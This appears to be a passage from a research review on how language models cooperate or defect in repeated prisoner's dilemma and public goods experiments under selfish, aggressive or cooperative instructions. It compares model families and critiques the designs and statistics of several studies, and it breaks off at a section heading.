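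Experimenters should also check that no strategies are missing. The first version of the study with Claude, Gemini and GPT used only 7 strategies for Gemini 3.1 Pro after self-criticism, instead of the planned 75. Zúñiga Bolívar later generated the full set and corrected the results.

### Selection in a small population

Willis and colleagues also asked which attitude would spread if people copied successful players. They used a Moran process, a simple model of selection in a small population. Each of twelve players plays all the others, choosing a new strategy from its attitude's set for every match. The simulation then copies one player, picked with probability proportional to its total points, and replaces a random player with the copy. This repeats until all twelve players have the same attitude.

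If the population starts with four players of each attitude and payoffs have no effect, each attitude takes over a third of the time. Zúñiga Bolívar ran the process 500 times per model. With strategies from the direct prompt, aggressive players took over in 14% of runs for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2% for each of the other three models. After self-criticism, Claude's rate rose from 2% to 23%.

Willis and colleagues warn that self-criticism can be dangerous because it makes aggression more viable. Claude's aggressive strategies became more viable largely because self-criticism had made them much less aggressive. In a population made up only of these strategies, players would earn 2.43 points a round after the rewrite, up from 1.00 before it. The warning fits Gemini 2.5 Flash better. Its aggressive players also won more often after self-criticism (21% of runs, up from 2%), but they still earned only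 1.49 points a round among themselves.

### Why a larger study found worse outcomes

In a later and much more pessimistic study, *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) told models to write either "exploitative" or "collective" strategies for group games. The first version of the paper compared three newer models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini) with DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B. It reported that newer models tend to produce worse outcomes for the group when players put their own gain first.

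The researchers then simulated users who copied successful combinations of model and attitude. In a public goods game, Claude's exploitative strategies won all 100 simulations, both in groups of 4 and in groups of 64. In a game about harvesting a shared resource that regrows, collective strategies won every simulation with groups of 4. With groups of 64, exploitative strategies won every simulation, 98 with Claude's and 2 with Gemini's. Players in these large groups achieved only 5% of the possible gain in total welfare, compared with 73% in the small groups.

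Zúñiga Bolívar notes that this result is in tension with the finding that aggressive players rarely take over, and suggests that population size or the selection method might explain it. The difference between the games is at least as likely an explanation. In a two-player match, a player can punish a defector by defecting, which makes aggression less rewarding. In a group, withholding a contribution to punish defectors also hurts the players who cooperated. Each player also has little influence on a group of 64, so defection is close to the best selfish play.

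The opponents were also different. In the Moran process, each model's aggressive strategies played only against strategies written by the same model, most of which were good at retaliating. In the larger study, Claude's exploitative strategies could also profit from the collective strategies of older and weaker models.

The two findings are therefore compatible. Newer models can write strategies that defect consistently, which score well in large groups but not against a single partner who retaliates. Newer models also weren't worse under every instruction. Only Claude's collective strategies achieved the best possible outcome in the resource game at every group size. A model that follows both instructions well will do more good when told to play collectively and more harm when told to play selfishly.

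A revised version of the study tests only three recent models, so it no longer compares newer models with older ones. It replaces "exploitative" with four words, including "selfish" and "self-interested". Each model wrote 512 strategies per attitude for each game. All three models' selfish strategies almost always defected in the final round, which suggests that models account well for a known final round when they plan the whole game ahead. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's selfish strategies were the most cooperative and by far the most likely to open with cooperation. The mildness of Gemini 3.1 Pro's aggressive strategies may therefore reflect a tendency that the two Gemini models share.

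Researchers could separate the effect of the games from that of the competition by having the same models write strategies for both pairs and large groups, then running each game once with a single model's strategies and once with a mix of all the models' strategies.

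## Running the test in public goods games

Public goods games can let players contribute any amount, which can show patterns that a choice between two moves can't. If a model told to play selfishly contributes an average of 5 of its 10 points per round, it may have given 5 points every round, given all 10 in half the rounds and nothing in the rest, or started at 10 and fallen steadily to 0.

Contributing the same intermediate amount every round suggests partial compliance with the instruction to play selfishly. Each point contributed reduces the contributor's payoff by the same amount, so a selfish player whose partner responds in proportion should contribute either everything or nothing. A constant contribution of 4 points probably reflects a compromise between the instruction and some other tendency, or a hedge against uncertainty about how the partner will respond.

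A decline over the rounds is harder to interpret, because it can happen without any selfish instruction. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) included a simple programmed player that contributes more when others do. Its contributions fell from 48% to 7% of the endowment, much as people's do. But contributions declined for only one of eleven language models, and seven contributed more at the end of the game than at the start. So if a model's contributions decline with a selfish instruction but not without it, the instruction probably caused the decline.

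The last round gives the clearest evidence if the players know it is the last, because any points contributed in that round by a player told to play selfishly are excess cooperation.

### Selfish pairs over twenty rounds

Long and Teplica paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3 235B, in their two-player game with 10 points per round and a multiplier of 1.6. The prompt told each model to "Prioritize collective welfare" or to "Prioritize maximizing your self-payoff", or gave neither instruction. This made nine combinations per pair, and the researchers ran 100 games of each in two versions. One version described the opponent as another AI agent. The other gave the opponent the model's own name, although no model in this study played against itself.

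Naming the opponent had a large effect when both players were told to play selfishly. The table shows how much each model's average contribution changed, in points per round, and includes a second study with different prompts.

| Model | Change in first study | Change in second study | Lowest possible cooperation rate with the name, first study |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +2.98 | +0.15 | 30% |
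| Claude Sonnet 4 | +3.25 | +0.53 | 33% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +1.96 | −0.47 | 20% |
| Qwen3 235B | +2.64 | −0.63 | 26% |

Long and Teplica plot the contribution levels and tabulate only the changes, but the changes limit what the levels could have been. Contributions ranged from 0 to 10 points, so a model whose average rose by 2.98 points when the prompt named the opponent must have averaged at least 2.98 points with the name and at most 7.02 without it. Long and Teplica write in one passage that selfish pairs contributed less when the opponent had their own name, but the table and the conclusions both show an increase.

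These minimum rates don't show that the models disobeyed. The two players in selfish pairs tended to match each other's contributions closely, and a selfish player whose partner matches it exactly should contribute everything in 19 of the 20 rounds. Llama's contributions often fell sharply towards the end, and Qwen's fell in the last round, as a selfish player's should. But Llama's fell this way under every instruction, including the collective one, so the decline can't be attributed to the selfish instruction.

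Matching also makes it hard to tell which model responded to the name. Qwen gave more with the name when told to be selfish and less when told to be collective. Llama's average changed in the same direction as Qwen's in all nine combinations, whatever Llama's own instruction was, so Llama may have been following its partner. First-round contributions support this, since they already differed by 2 to 3 points between the two versions for every model except Llama.

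### The same test with different prompts

In the second study, the effect of the name on selfish pairs almost disappeared. Long and Teplica had Gemini 2.5 Flash reword the prompts, so the selfish instruction became "Maximize your individual point accumulation". They also no longer asked for reasoning before each contribution or repeated the rules and the opponent's identity every round.

The researchers changed the reminders because Claude had sometimes reacted oddly to the repetition. It mentioned a "reminder" in 41 rounds, and in one game it described the seventh reminder as increasing the emphasis on competition. Such comments were rare in 18,000 rounds, so they probably explain little of the average effect. The researchers changed the wording, the reasoning and the reminders together, so nobody can say which of them mattered.

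The table of changes includes twelve cases, counting mixed pairs, in which a model was told to play selfishly. Naming raised that model's contribution in ten of them in the first study but in only four in the second. So for selfish players, the table doesn't support Long and Teplica's conclusion that the effects of naming survived in a weaker form.

Average contributions must also have changed between the studies. For GPT-4o in selfish pairs, the gap between the two versions shrank by 2.84 points, so its average changed by at least 1.42 points in at least one version. The same calculation gives at least 1.2 points for each of the other models. A change of 1.2 points is 12 percentage points of cooperation, caused by differences in the prompt that did not affect the payoffs. As with the prose and bulleted personas, a residual cooperation rate measured with one selfish prompt may not hold for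 another.

The last round changed too. Llama still stopped contributing in it under every instruction, but Qwen no longer did.

### Why a selfish model might cooperate with its own copy

A model that thinks its opponent will choose as it does has a selfish reason to contribute, since each player earns more when both give everything than when both give nothing. A partial match can be enough. In this game, the model expects to earn more by contributing if it thinks the other player's contribution will rise by more than a quarter of a point with each extra point it gives.

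Whether a player should reason this way is controversial, because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's. Long and Teplica suspect that the models reasoned in a similar way, since they occasionally mentioned that both players were AIs with similar reasoning abilities. But the models seldom mentioned playing against themselves.

A larger study had similar results. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven models and found that models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy. The opponent's identity seems to matter mainly for what it suggests about the opponent's behaviour. Kundu and colleagues found that models differ widely in how they respond to information about similarity, so naming the opponent could change how models compare with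 each other as well as their average cooperation.

### Four players

Long and Teplica's third study put four real copies of one model in a group, gave them all the same instruction, and ran 50 games per condition. The multiplier stayed at 1.6, but each contributed point now returned only 0.4 points to the contributor, a net loss of 0.6 points instead of 0.2.

The larger loss per point makes contributing much harder to justify on selfish grounds. In the two-player game, suppose the partner raises its next contribution by a fraction s of any increase in the player's own. Contributing an extra point loses the player 0.2 now and brings back 0.8s in the next round, so it gives a net gain when s is above 0.25.

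With four players, suppose each of the others responds in the same way to the average contribution of the three players it sees. One extra point then raises their combined contribution by s in the next round. They also respond to one another, so a further 2s²/3 follows in the round after, and so on. In a long game, the total is

s + 2s²/3 + 4s³/9 + … = s/(1 − 2s/3).

Each of those points returns 0.4 to the player, so their total return exceeds the cost of 0.6 only when s is above 0.75. If partners match half of any change in the player's contribution, a selfish player should therefore contribute everything in the two-player game, except near the end, and nothing in the four-player game.

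Naming the other players in the prompt again had inconsistent effects on selfish players. Claude's contributions didn't change significantly. Llama's were similar for the first five rounds, but then fell earlier and further when the prompt named the other players as Llama. Qwen contributed up to 2.5 points more with the name, and GPT-4o's increase was not significant. Collective groups of Claude and Llama contributed more with the name, although collective pairs in the first study had contributed less.

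The four-player prompts were also faulty because they told the models to give a reason before contributing, but the required answer format had room only for a number.

### Other groups with selfish players

Few other repeated group experiments give an explicitly selfish instruction, and the recent ones measure different things.

Willis and colleagues asked models for whole strategies for a game where each player contributes everything or nothing and the pot doubles. They tested selfish strategies from three models against every possible history of a seven-round game with three opponents. Claude Haiku 4.5's strategies cooperated in 8% of histories, GPT-5.4 Mini's in 9% and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's in 14%.

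Those percentages mostly describe the last round, because 4,096 of the 5,461 histories lead up to it. The selfish strategies almost always defected in that round, so they could have cooperated a good deal in earlier rounds despite the low averages. If they had never cooperated in the last round, the same averages would mean they cooperated in about 32%, 36% and 56% of the earlier histories.

The researchers also mixed selfish and collective strategies from the same model in groups of 4 to 256. In this game, their measure of group welfare equals the share of players who contribute. With Claude and GPT, contributions collapsed when the share of collective strategies fell to around 40%. All-selfish GPT groups contributed almost nothing, while all-selfish Gemini groups kept contributing at a good level. Testing a selfish strategy only among other selfish players could therefore miss how much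 it contributes when others do.

In another of their games, everyone receives 2 points if at least half the group contributes 1 point each. A selfish player in a group of four should contribute if it expects exactly one of the others to do so. If it expects the others to repeat their last moves, it should contribute in a quarter of histories after the first round. The selfish strategies cooperated in a similar share of histories, 19% to 24%, but some of these may have been histories in which a selfish player should not contribute.

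*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) tested groups of four players in which one had a different persona from the other three. All four were copies of Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google. In each of 30 rounds, a player either harvested apples for itself or cleaned up waste that would otherwise reduce everyone's harvest. With the deceptive persona, the model was told to mislead others for its own benefit. With the neutral persona, it was told to maximise only its own payoff, which is also a mildly selfish instruction. The table shows average payoffs per round in groups with three benevolent players.

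| Single player | Its payoff, no messages | Each other player's payoff, no messages | Its payoff, with messages | Each other player's payoff, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 3.76 | 2.14 | 7.13 | 1.38 |
| Neutral | 4.03 | 1.72 | 1.50 | 2.39 |

Without messages, the neutral player exploited the group about as well as the deceptive one. With messages, it earned less than the players around it, while a deceptive player in the same position earned almost five times as much. Cleaning earns nothing, so the neutral player probably cleaned far more than its own payoff justified. At least in this small model, conversation can apparently produce a lot of excess cooperation even when the model's only stated goal is its own payoff.

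The experiment also reversed each chosen move with a probability of 10%. A player that always chose to harvest would therefore appear to clean in 10% of rounds, so Tirapongprasert and colleagues had to record the intended moves separately. A residual cooperation rate should be calculated from the intended moves.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In each of ten rounds, four players received 20 tokens each and chose how many to contribute. Each contributed token returned 0.4 tokens to every player. The prompts had a neutral, cooperative or competitive framing.

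The competitive framing had no significant effect on average across the six sizes of Qwen model because the direction of its effect depended on model size. Smaller models opened with higher contributions under the competitive framing than under the cooperative one, while larger models opened with lower ones. Teo takes this to mean that only the larger models understood the framing.

Averaged over all the settings, models of every size raised their contributions slightly over the game, by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens a round, whereas people lowered theirs by 0.91. When a prompt stated that the current round was the last, the largest model still contributed its usual amount at four of five randomness settings. In a separate test, it contributed 0.47 to 0.70 tokens more for each extra token in the other players' average contribution. An increase of at least 0.75 is needed for contributing to increase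 a player's own payoff in this game, so a selfish player in a group of such models should contribute nothing.

### Choosing the game and the prompt

The multiplier and group size determine how much a selfish player loses by contributing. The next table applies the calculation above to several designs. "Matching needed" is the smallest response from the other players that would make contributing worthwhile in a very long game.

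| Design | Players | Multiplier | Cost of contributing one point | Matching needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and Teplica, pairs | 2 | 1.6 | 0.20 | 25% |
| Long and Teplica, groups; Teo | 4 | 1.6 | 0.60 | 75% |
| Huynh and colleagues, lowest multiplier | 3 | 1.1 | 0.63 | 93% |
| Huynh and colleagues, middle multiplier | 3 | 2.0 | 0.33 | 40% |
| Huynh and colleagues, highest multiplier | 3 | 2.9 | 0.03 | 3% |
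| Willis and colleagues, small groups | 4 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 60% |
| Willis and colleagues, large groups | 64 | 2.0 | 0.97 | 98% |

A multiplier of about half the group size suits this test because it is neither too close to the group size nor too close to 1. With three players and a multiplier of 2.9, a player who contributes 10 points loses only a third of a point overall, so a careless model and a generous one can look alike. With a multiplier of 1.1, a 10-point contribution creates only 1 extra point for the whole group, so even a generous player might not bother.

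Changing the group size always changes what a player loses by contributing or what the group gains. If an experimenter moves from two players to four and keeps the multiplier at 1.6, a player's loss on each point contributed rises from 0.2 to 0.6. Raising the multiplier to 3.2 keeps the loss at 0.2, but each point then creates 2.2 extra points for the group instead of 0.6. It is best to run both versions, because a difference that appears in only one of them may come from the payoffs.

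Excess cooperation is easier to identify in large groups. With 64 players and a multiplier of 2, a player would need more than 40 further rounds to recover a contribution, even if the others matched the average contribution perfectly. If the others respond this gradually, every contribution by a selfish player in a 20-round game is excess. This doesn't hold if some of them cooperate only above a certain number of contributors, because one player's contribution could then be enough to make them cooperate.

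Feedback determines whether a player can reward or punish a particular player. In a pair, the total contribution shows what the partner gave, but in a group of four, the same total could come from three moderate contributors or from one generous player and two free-riders. Showing individual contributions makes it easier to recognise a partner that reciprocates, so a selfish player has more reason to test for one. To measure excess alone, the experimenter can script the other players to contribute fixed amounts and tell the model so, which makes the feedback irrelevant to a selfish player.

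The prompt should state the number of rounds and describe the opponent in the same words under every instruction. If the opponent's identity is part of the question, it needs its own condition. The request for reasoning also needs its own condition, as it sharply lowered GPT-4o's contributions in Li and Shirado's single-round game. Testing every combination of reasoning, the opponent's name and repeated reminders takes eight conditions and would separate the effects of the changes that Long and Teplica made together.

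A hundred games per condition are enough to detect an effect as large as theirs. A game's average contribution lies between 0 and 10, so the standard error of a difference between two conditions is at most about 0.7 points. A 3-point effect would be easy to detect, but a half-point effect would, in the worst case, need well over a thousand games per condition. The experimenter should report the overall average, the averages for the first and last rounds, and the share of contributions that were exactly 0 or 10.

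## Comparing model families

A low cooperation rate when a model is told to play selfishly is a sign of obedience only if the model cooperates more without that instruction. Comparisons between Claude (Anthropic), GPT (OpenAI), Gemini (Google) and other families often can't establish this, because most studies report only one of the two rates.

### What a fair comparison needs

Models are hard to rank even when their cooperation rates with and without the instruction to play selfishly come from the same game. The instruction can't lower cooperation by more than 1.5 percentage points in a model that cooperates only 1.5% of the time by default. Dividing the drop by the default rate removes that limit, but the ratio is very noisy for models that start near zero.

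A tit-for-tat partner is more informative for those models. A selfish player should cooperate with this partner until the last round, so an instruction to earn as much as possible should raise the cooperation rate of a model that otherwise always defects.

Every model should play against the same partner, because the partner affects how much a model cooperates. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), models from several families cooperated more with partners that had a good reputation or played generously. When each model plays a copy of itself, the partner changes along with the model. A scripted partner can be kept the same for every model.

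The models being compared also need the same reasoning setting. In Li and Shirado's public goods game, GPT-4o contributed about two thirds less when it had to write out its reasoning, so a family could look selfish just because the experimenter turned reasoning on for it.

### Defaults in 25 models

The largest set of default cooperation rates comes from Affonso, who tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. The rates cover ten of these games: four prisoner's dilemmas, three public goods games and three other dilemmas about shared costs or resources. The prompts stated the number of rounds. Affonso planned to vary the goal in the prompt but did not do so at scale, so the study has no results for selfish instructions.

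The table shows seven of the models. The middle columns give the cooperation rate in rounds after the partner cooperated and after it defected.

| Model | Default rate | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | Last of ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0% | 88.7% | 8.8% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
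| GPT-4.1 | 53.7% | 72.2% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7% | 62.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3% | 12.5% | 6.1% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

Opus 4.6 had the highest default cooperation rate and GPT-5 Nano the lowest. The models were much more alike in games that didn't call for cooperation, such as auctions and coordination games, so the low rates probably don't come from a general inability to play.

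Models with similar average cooperation rates can behave differently in the last round, when the partner can no longer retaliate. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 54% of games in round nine and in none in round ten, while Opus 4.6 cooperated about as often in both rounds. People typically cooperate in 10% to 20% of last rounds, according to Affonso. Opus 4.6 hadn't been told to be selfish, so its last-round cooperation wasn't disobedience. An instruction to play selfishly could lower its last-round rate, but not Gemini 3 Pro's, which is already zero.

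The study's comparisons among the larger models are fairer than its comparisons between larger and small models. Nine larger models played only scripted partners, playing each one once per game. The other 16, mostly small models, also played each other and themselves. As a result, Opus 4.6's partners had cooperated in 72% of the preceding rounds, compared with 50% for the partners of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model.

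If both models' partners had cooperated half the time, Opus 4.6 would have cooperated in about 49% of moves after the first round and Haiku 4.5 in about 37%, based on how often each model cooperated after its partner cooperated or defected. This gap is 12 points, compared with 32 in the published averages. The true gap is probably in between, because a model's own defections also make some partners less cooperative. The adjustment hardly affects the comparison with GPT-5 Nano, which cooperated only 2% of the time even after its partner had cooperated.

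### One model with two opposite defaults

In Affonso's study, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in 19.9% of moves, and more often after its partner defected (22%) than after it cooperated (14%). Pal and colleagues found the same model very cooperative. It opened with cooperation in all 50 trials and continued in all 50 when both players had cooperated in the previous round. In full ten-round games, it never defected.

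The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain this. Pal and colleagues used only the prisoner's dilemma and settings that make a model's answers nearly the same each time, while Affonso used ten games and a setting that allows much more variation. According to Affonso's supplement, the letter standing for cooperation could also change from one round to the next, so a weaker model that copied letters from the history would appear to respond strangely to its partner. Neither study tested these explanations. Comparing Llama's default cooperation rate from one study with its instructed rate from the other could therefore give a misleading estimate of the instruction's effect.

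### Five models with and without a selfish instruction

Pal and colleagues also measured both rates in the same experiment, which makes theirs one of the few clean comparisons between families. The table gives the share of cooperative answers with and without one extra sentence in the prompt. It covers the opening move and the four possible outcomes of the previous round, with 50 answers for each situation. This share can differ from the cooperation rate in an actual game, where some situations come up far more often than others.

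| Model | No extra sentence | Told to maximise its own points | Told to think about winning | Told to outscore the other agent | Told to exploit the other agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-5 | 71% | 62% | 50% | 1% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 5% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

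Claude had the highest default cooperation rate, at 80%, but defected every time under all four instructions. A model that cooperates often by default can therefore still stop completely when told to play selfishly. GPT-4o's rate fell by only 40 points under the last three instructions, half as much as Claude's, but it started at 40% and fell to zero.

GPT-5 seems to have best distinguished between being told to maximise its own points and being told to get more points than the other agent. It kept cooperating under the first instruction, which can be sensible with a partner that reciprocates, and almost stopped under the second. Llama gave nearly the same answers to both instructions. It cooperated until its partner defected, so even when told to finish ahead, it would only tie with a partner that always cooperates.

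This difference may not come from the developers' training methods. GPT-5 ran with high reasoning effort, and GPT-4o, from the same developer, behaved much more like Claude and Gemini. The default prompt also said that the final reward was the total number of points, so the models were given some suggestion about the goal even in the first column.

### Families told to maximise their own points

Tewolde and colleagues gave all their models the same mild instruction to play selfishly in four social dilemmas. In single-round games, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash (with and without reasoning) and Qwen3 30B nearly always defected. GPT-4o, from 2024, cooperated about half the time in three of the games and about 20% of the time in the public goods game.

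GPT-4o sometimes cooperated for reasons other than kindness. The models could assign probabilities to their moves, and in some cases GPT-4o recognised that one move was always better but still randomised to "stay unpredictable". An experimenter who counted only the moves would record this as cooperation despite an instruction to play selfishly.

In Affonso's study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 cooperated in 32% of known last rounds without being told to maximise its points. A known last round resembles a single-round game because the partner can't respond. When Claude was told to maximise its points in a single round, it almost never cooperated. The instruction may have removed the difference between Claude and the other recent models, although the two studies also differed in their games and prompts.

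When Tewolde and colleagues repeated the games with an 80% chance of another round, the differences between families were small. On a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates, average earnings ranged from 0.50 for GPT-4o to 0.65 for Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning. Each combination of models played only three times, and the published margins of error, 0.12 to 0.18, are about as large as the gap between those two averages.

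An older study found a much larger difference between developers. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros gave OpenAI and Google models identical prompts that told them to maximise their total score, and varied the chance that a match would end after each round.

| Models | Chance of ending | Gemini | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 | 10% | 63% | 81% |
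| Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 | 25% | 47% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini | 10% | 85% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini | 25% | 77% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini | 75% | 2% | 96% |

The last row is the clearest evidence of excess cooperation in either study. With these payoffs (5, 3, 1 and 0), steady cooperation can be in a selfish player's interest only if the game has at least a 50% chance of continuing after each round. Here the chance was 25%, and Gemini adapted to this but GPT-4o mini did not.

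But the comparison rests on one tournament. More successful players gained copies after each phase, and GPT-4o mini had disappeared by the third of five phases. Its two copies each played 23 matches per phase, with about 1.3 rounds per match, so its 96% figure is based on roughly 120 decisions. That is easily enough to distinguish 96% from 2%, but it is weak evidence of how OpenAI's models play in general.

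In the long games, the gap between the developers was 18 points for one pair of models and 2 points for the next. It was also small when the partners were mainly other language models. In a tournament with a 10% chance of ending, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 92.5% of moves, GPT-4o mini in 95.7% and Claude 3 Haiku in 95.8%. Payne and Alloui-Cros's descriptions of Gemini as ruthless and OpenAI's models as trusting fit the short games much better than the long ones.

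### Instructed results side by side

The next table lists results from studies that told models to play selfishly or aggressively. The measures differ so much that only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Study and measure | Claude | Gemini | GPT | Other families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tewolde and colleagues: single round, maximise own points | Sonnet 4.5: near 0% | 3 Flash: near 0% | GPT-5.2: near 0%; GPT-4o: about 50% in most games | Qwen3 30B: near 0% |
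| *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*: very short matches, maximise total score | Not tested | 2.5 Flash: 2% | GPT-4o mini: 96% | Not tested |
| Pal and colleagues: five situations, maximise own points | Sonnet 4: 0% | 2.5 Pro: 5% | GPT-4o: 6%; GPT-5: 62% | Llama 3.3: 40% |
| Huynh and colleagues: "You are selfish", penalties at a factor of 1 | Haiku 4.5: 36% | 3.1 Flash-Lite: 29%; 3.5 Flash-Lite: 65% | GPT-5.4 Nano: 60% | Qwen3 235B: 77%; Grok 4.20: 97% |
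| Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*: aggressive strategies against cooperative ones | Sonnet 4.6: 30% | 2.5 Flash: 9%; 3.1 Pro: 63% | GPT-5.4 Mini: 3% | Not tested |
| Zúñiga Bolívar, Chinese models: same measure | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Qwen3-Max: 0%; DeepSeek V4 Pro: 28%; Kimi K2.5: 29%; GLM-5.1: 32% |
| Willis and colleagues: selfish strategies, share of public goods histories | Haiku 4.5: 8% | 3.1 Flash-Lite: 14% | GPT-5.4 Mini: 9% | Not tested |

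No family is the most cooperative in every row. Among the three largest families, a GPT model has the highest rate in the first three rows, and a Gemini model has the highest in the other rows that include them. Claude never has the highest rate, even though its larger models had the highest default rates in Affonso's study. So an experimenter can't use a family's default rate to predict how much its models will cooperate when told to play selfishly.

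The method matters even when the models are closely related. GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies cooperated in 3% of moves, which shows that a small GPT model can produce consistently selfish play when it has to write a whole plan. GPT-5.4 Nano cooperated in 60% of moves when a one-line trait called it selfish, about as often as when the trait called it cooperative.

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ranks at opposite ends in two studies. Huynh and colleagues prompted six models with one-line traits, and Gemini separated the two instructions better than the other five. Willis and colleagues asked three models for whole strategies, and Gemini's selfish strategies were the most cooperative and its collective strategies the least cooperative. The prompts and games differed, and Huynh and colleagues used a preview version, but a statement such as "Gemini follows selfish instructions well" would still be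 true in only one of the two experiments.

Even within one experiment, the ranking depends on the outcome measured. Zúñiga Bolívar calls GPT-5.4 Mini the most cooperative of the four models in the first strategy study because its cooperative players took over the simulated population most often, in 53% of runs with the direct prompt compared with 42% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies were the harshest of the four. Strategies that always defect earn little against partners that retaliate, so they die out and cooperative players take over. A model can therefore look more cooperative in the simulation because it followed the aggressive instruction more literally.

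The rates in the table also combine cooperation that serves a selfish goal with cooperation that doesn't. The first two rows are the easiest to interpret because a selfish player had little or no reason to cooperate there. In those rows, only GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini kept cooperating much, and GPT-5.2 behaved like the recent models from other developers. A model's generation seems to matter more than its family in those two rows.

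### Whether alignment training explains the differences

Affonso argues that model families differ because of their developers' alignment training, the stage that makes a model helpful and considerate. Affonso's proposed explanation for Claude's high cooperation rates is constitutional AI, a method in which a model learns partly from critiques based on a written list of principles. Some evidence supports this argument. Against the same scripted partners, the four larger Claude models cooperated in 69% to 72% of moves, while the larger Gemini and GPT models cooperated in 23% to 56%. Claude models also wrote about fairness and mutual benefit two to three times as often as other developers' models when they explained their moves.

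But the study tested only finished models. It didn't compare a model before and after alignment training, or give the same pretrained model two kinds of training. Affonso acknowledges that the data can't identify the cause. Claude models explain themselves in similar vocabulary, but that similarity could come from any part of their shared development.

Affonso also states that the developer explains more of the variation in cooperation than size, reasoning or generation does. The supplementary table cited for this lists averages and ranges by developer but doesn't compare the four factors. In a rough check using the published rates for the 20 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, grouping the models by developer accounts for 36% of the variance in cooperation rates, while grouping them into the larger models and the mostly small ones accounts for 38%. The second grouping combines size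 with the choice of partners, so it doesn't prove that size matters more, but the developer isn't clearly the dominant factor.

Claude models had an average cooperation rate of 60%, compared with 35% for Gemini and 30% for GPT, so almost all of the difference between the three developers comes from Anthropic. Claude's lead disappears among the small models, where Gemini 3 Flash (57%), GPT-4o Mini (50%) and Qwen 3.5 Flash (49%) all cooperated more than Claude Haiku 4.5 (40%). If constitutional AI makes models cooperative, it is unclear why it had so much less effect on Haiku.

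Model size probably has its own effect on cooperation. GPT-4.1 Mini cooperated in 38.5% of moves and the smaller GPT-4.1 Nano did so in 15.1%, although both came from the same developer and generation and played in the same group.

Cooperation changed even more between generations. The rate for OpenAI's Mini models fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o to 38.5% with GPT-4.1 and 6.3% with GPT-5, while the rate for Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% to 28.5% to 56.8% over three generations. Neither trend is a reliable guide to newer models, because GPT-5.4 was back at 48.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro was 20 points below Gemini 3 Pro. Replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini would roughly double defections, from about 50% of moves to 94%. Affonso warns that the new model "defects 33 times more frequently", but that figure is the fall in cooperation from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Nano, which is also a smaller model.

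These swings make it hard to attribute a fixed character to a developer's models. Changes in training between versions may well have caused the swings, but that is a much weaker claim than saying that one alignment method produces cooperative models and another doesn't.

In Affonso's comparisons within a model, turning reasoning on lowered cooperation by only half a point in Haiku 4.5 and two points in Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is some evidence that reasoning doesn't explain the gaps between those families. But reasoning had a large effect on GPT-4o in Li and Shirado's experiment, so the small effect may not hold for other models.

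The studies of written strategies have a similar problem. In the first, Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that the developer is the strongest correlate of the outcome. But the cooperation rates of its two Gemini models' aggressive strategies differed by 54 points, twice the 27-point gap between Claude and GPT. The study of Chinese models concludes that each laboratory sets its models' cooperative tendencies, but it tested only one model from each of four laboratories. It does show that "Chinese models" isn't a useful category here. Aggressive players took over 1% to 9% of simulated populations depending on the model, while the Chinese and Western models both averaged 5%.

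Researchers could separate these influences better by testing several model sizes and generations from each developer, with reasoning both on and off. To isolate the effect of alignment training, they would need models with the same pretraining that differ only in their later training.

### Models without instructed results

None of the studies in the table above tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 with instructions to play selfishly. Cooperation changed so much between earlier generations that results for their predecessors don't reliably predict how these models would play.

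The table also has no instructed results for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro or the full-size GPT-5.4, whose defaults are among the best documented. Opus 4.6 would be the most useful to test, because it cooperated the most by default of the 25 models and often cooperated in the last round. If one sentence about maximising points cut its last-round cooperation to near zero, as may have happened with Sonnet 4.5, then even the most cooperative default would be easy to override. Grok appears only in the experiment with faulty Arabic and Chinese prompts, so its 97% is weak evidence about the family.

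## Testing whether selfish instructions are followed less faithfully

Comparing how faithfully models follow selfish and cooperative instructions requires a common scale, and the choice of scale can reverse the result.

### Four measures

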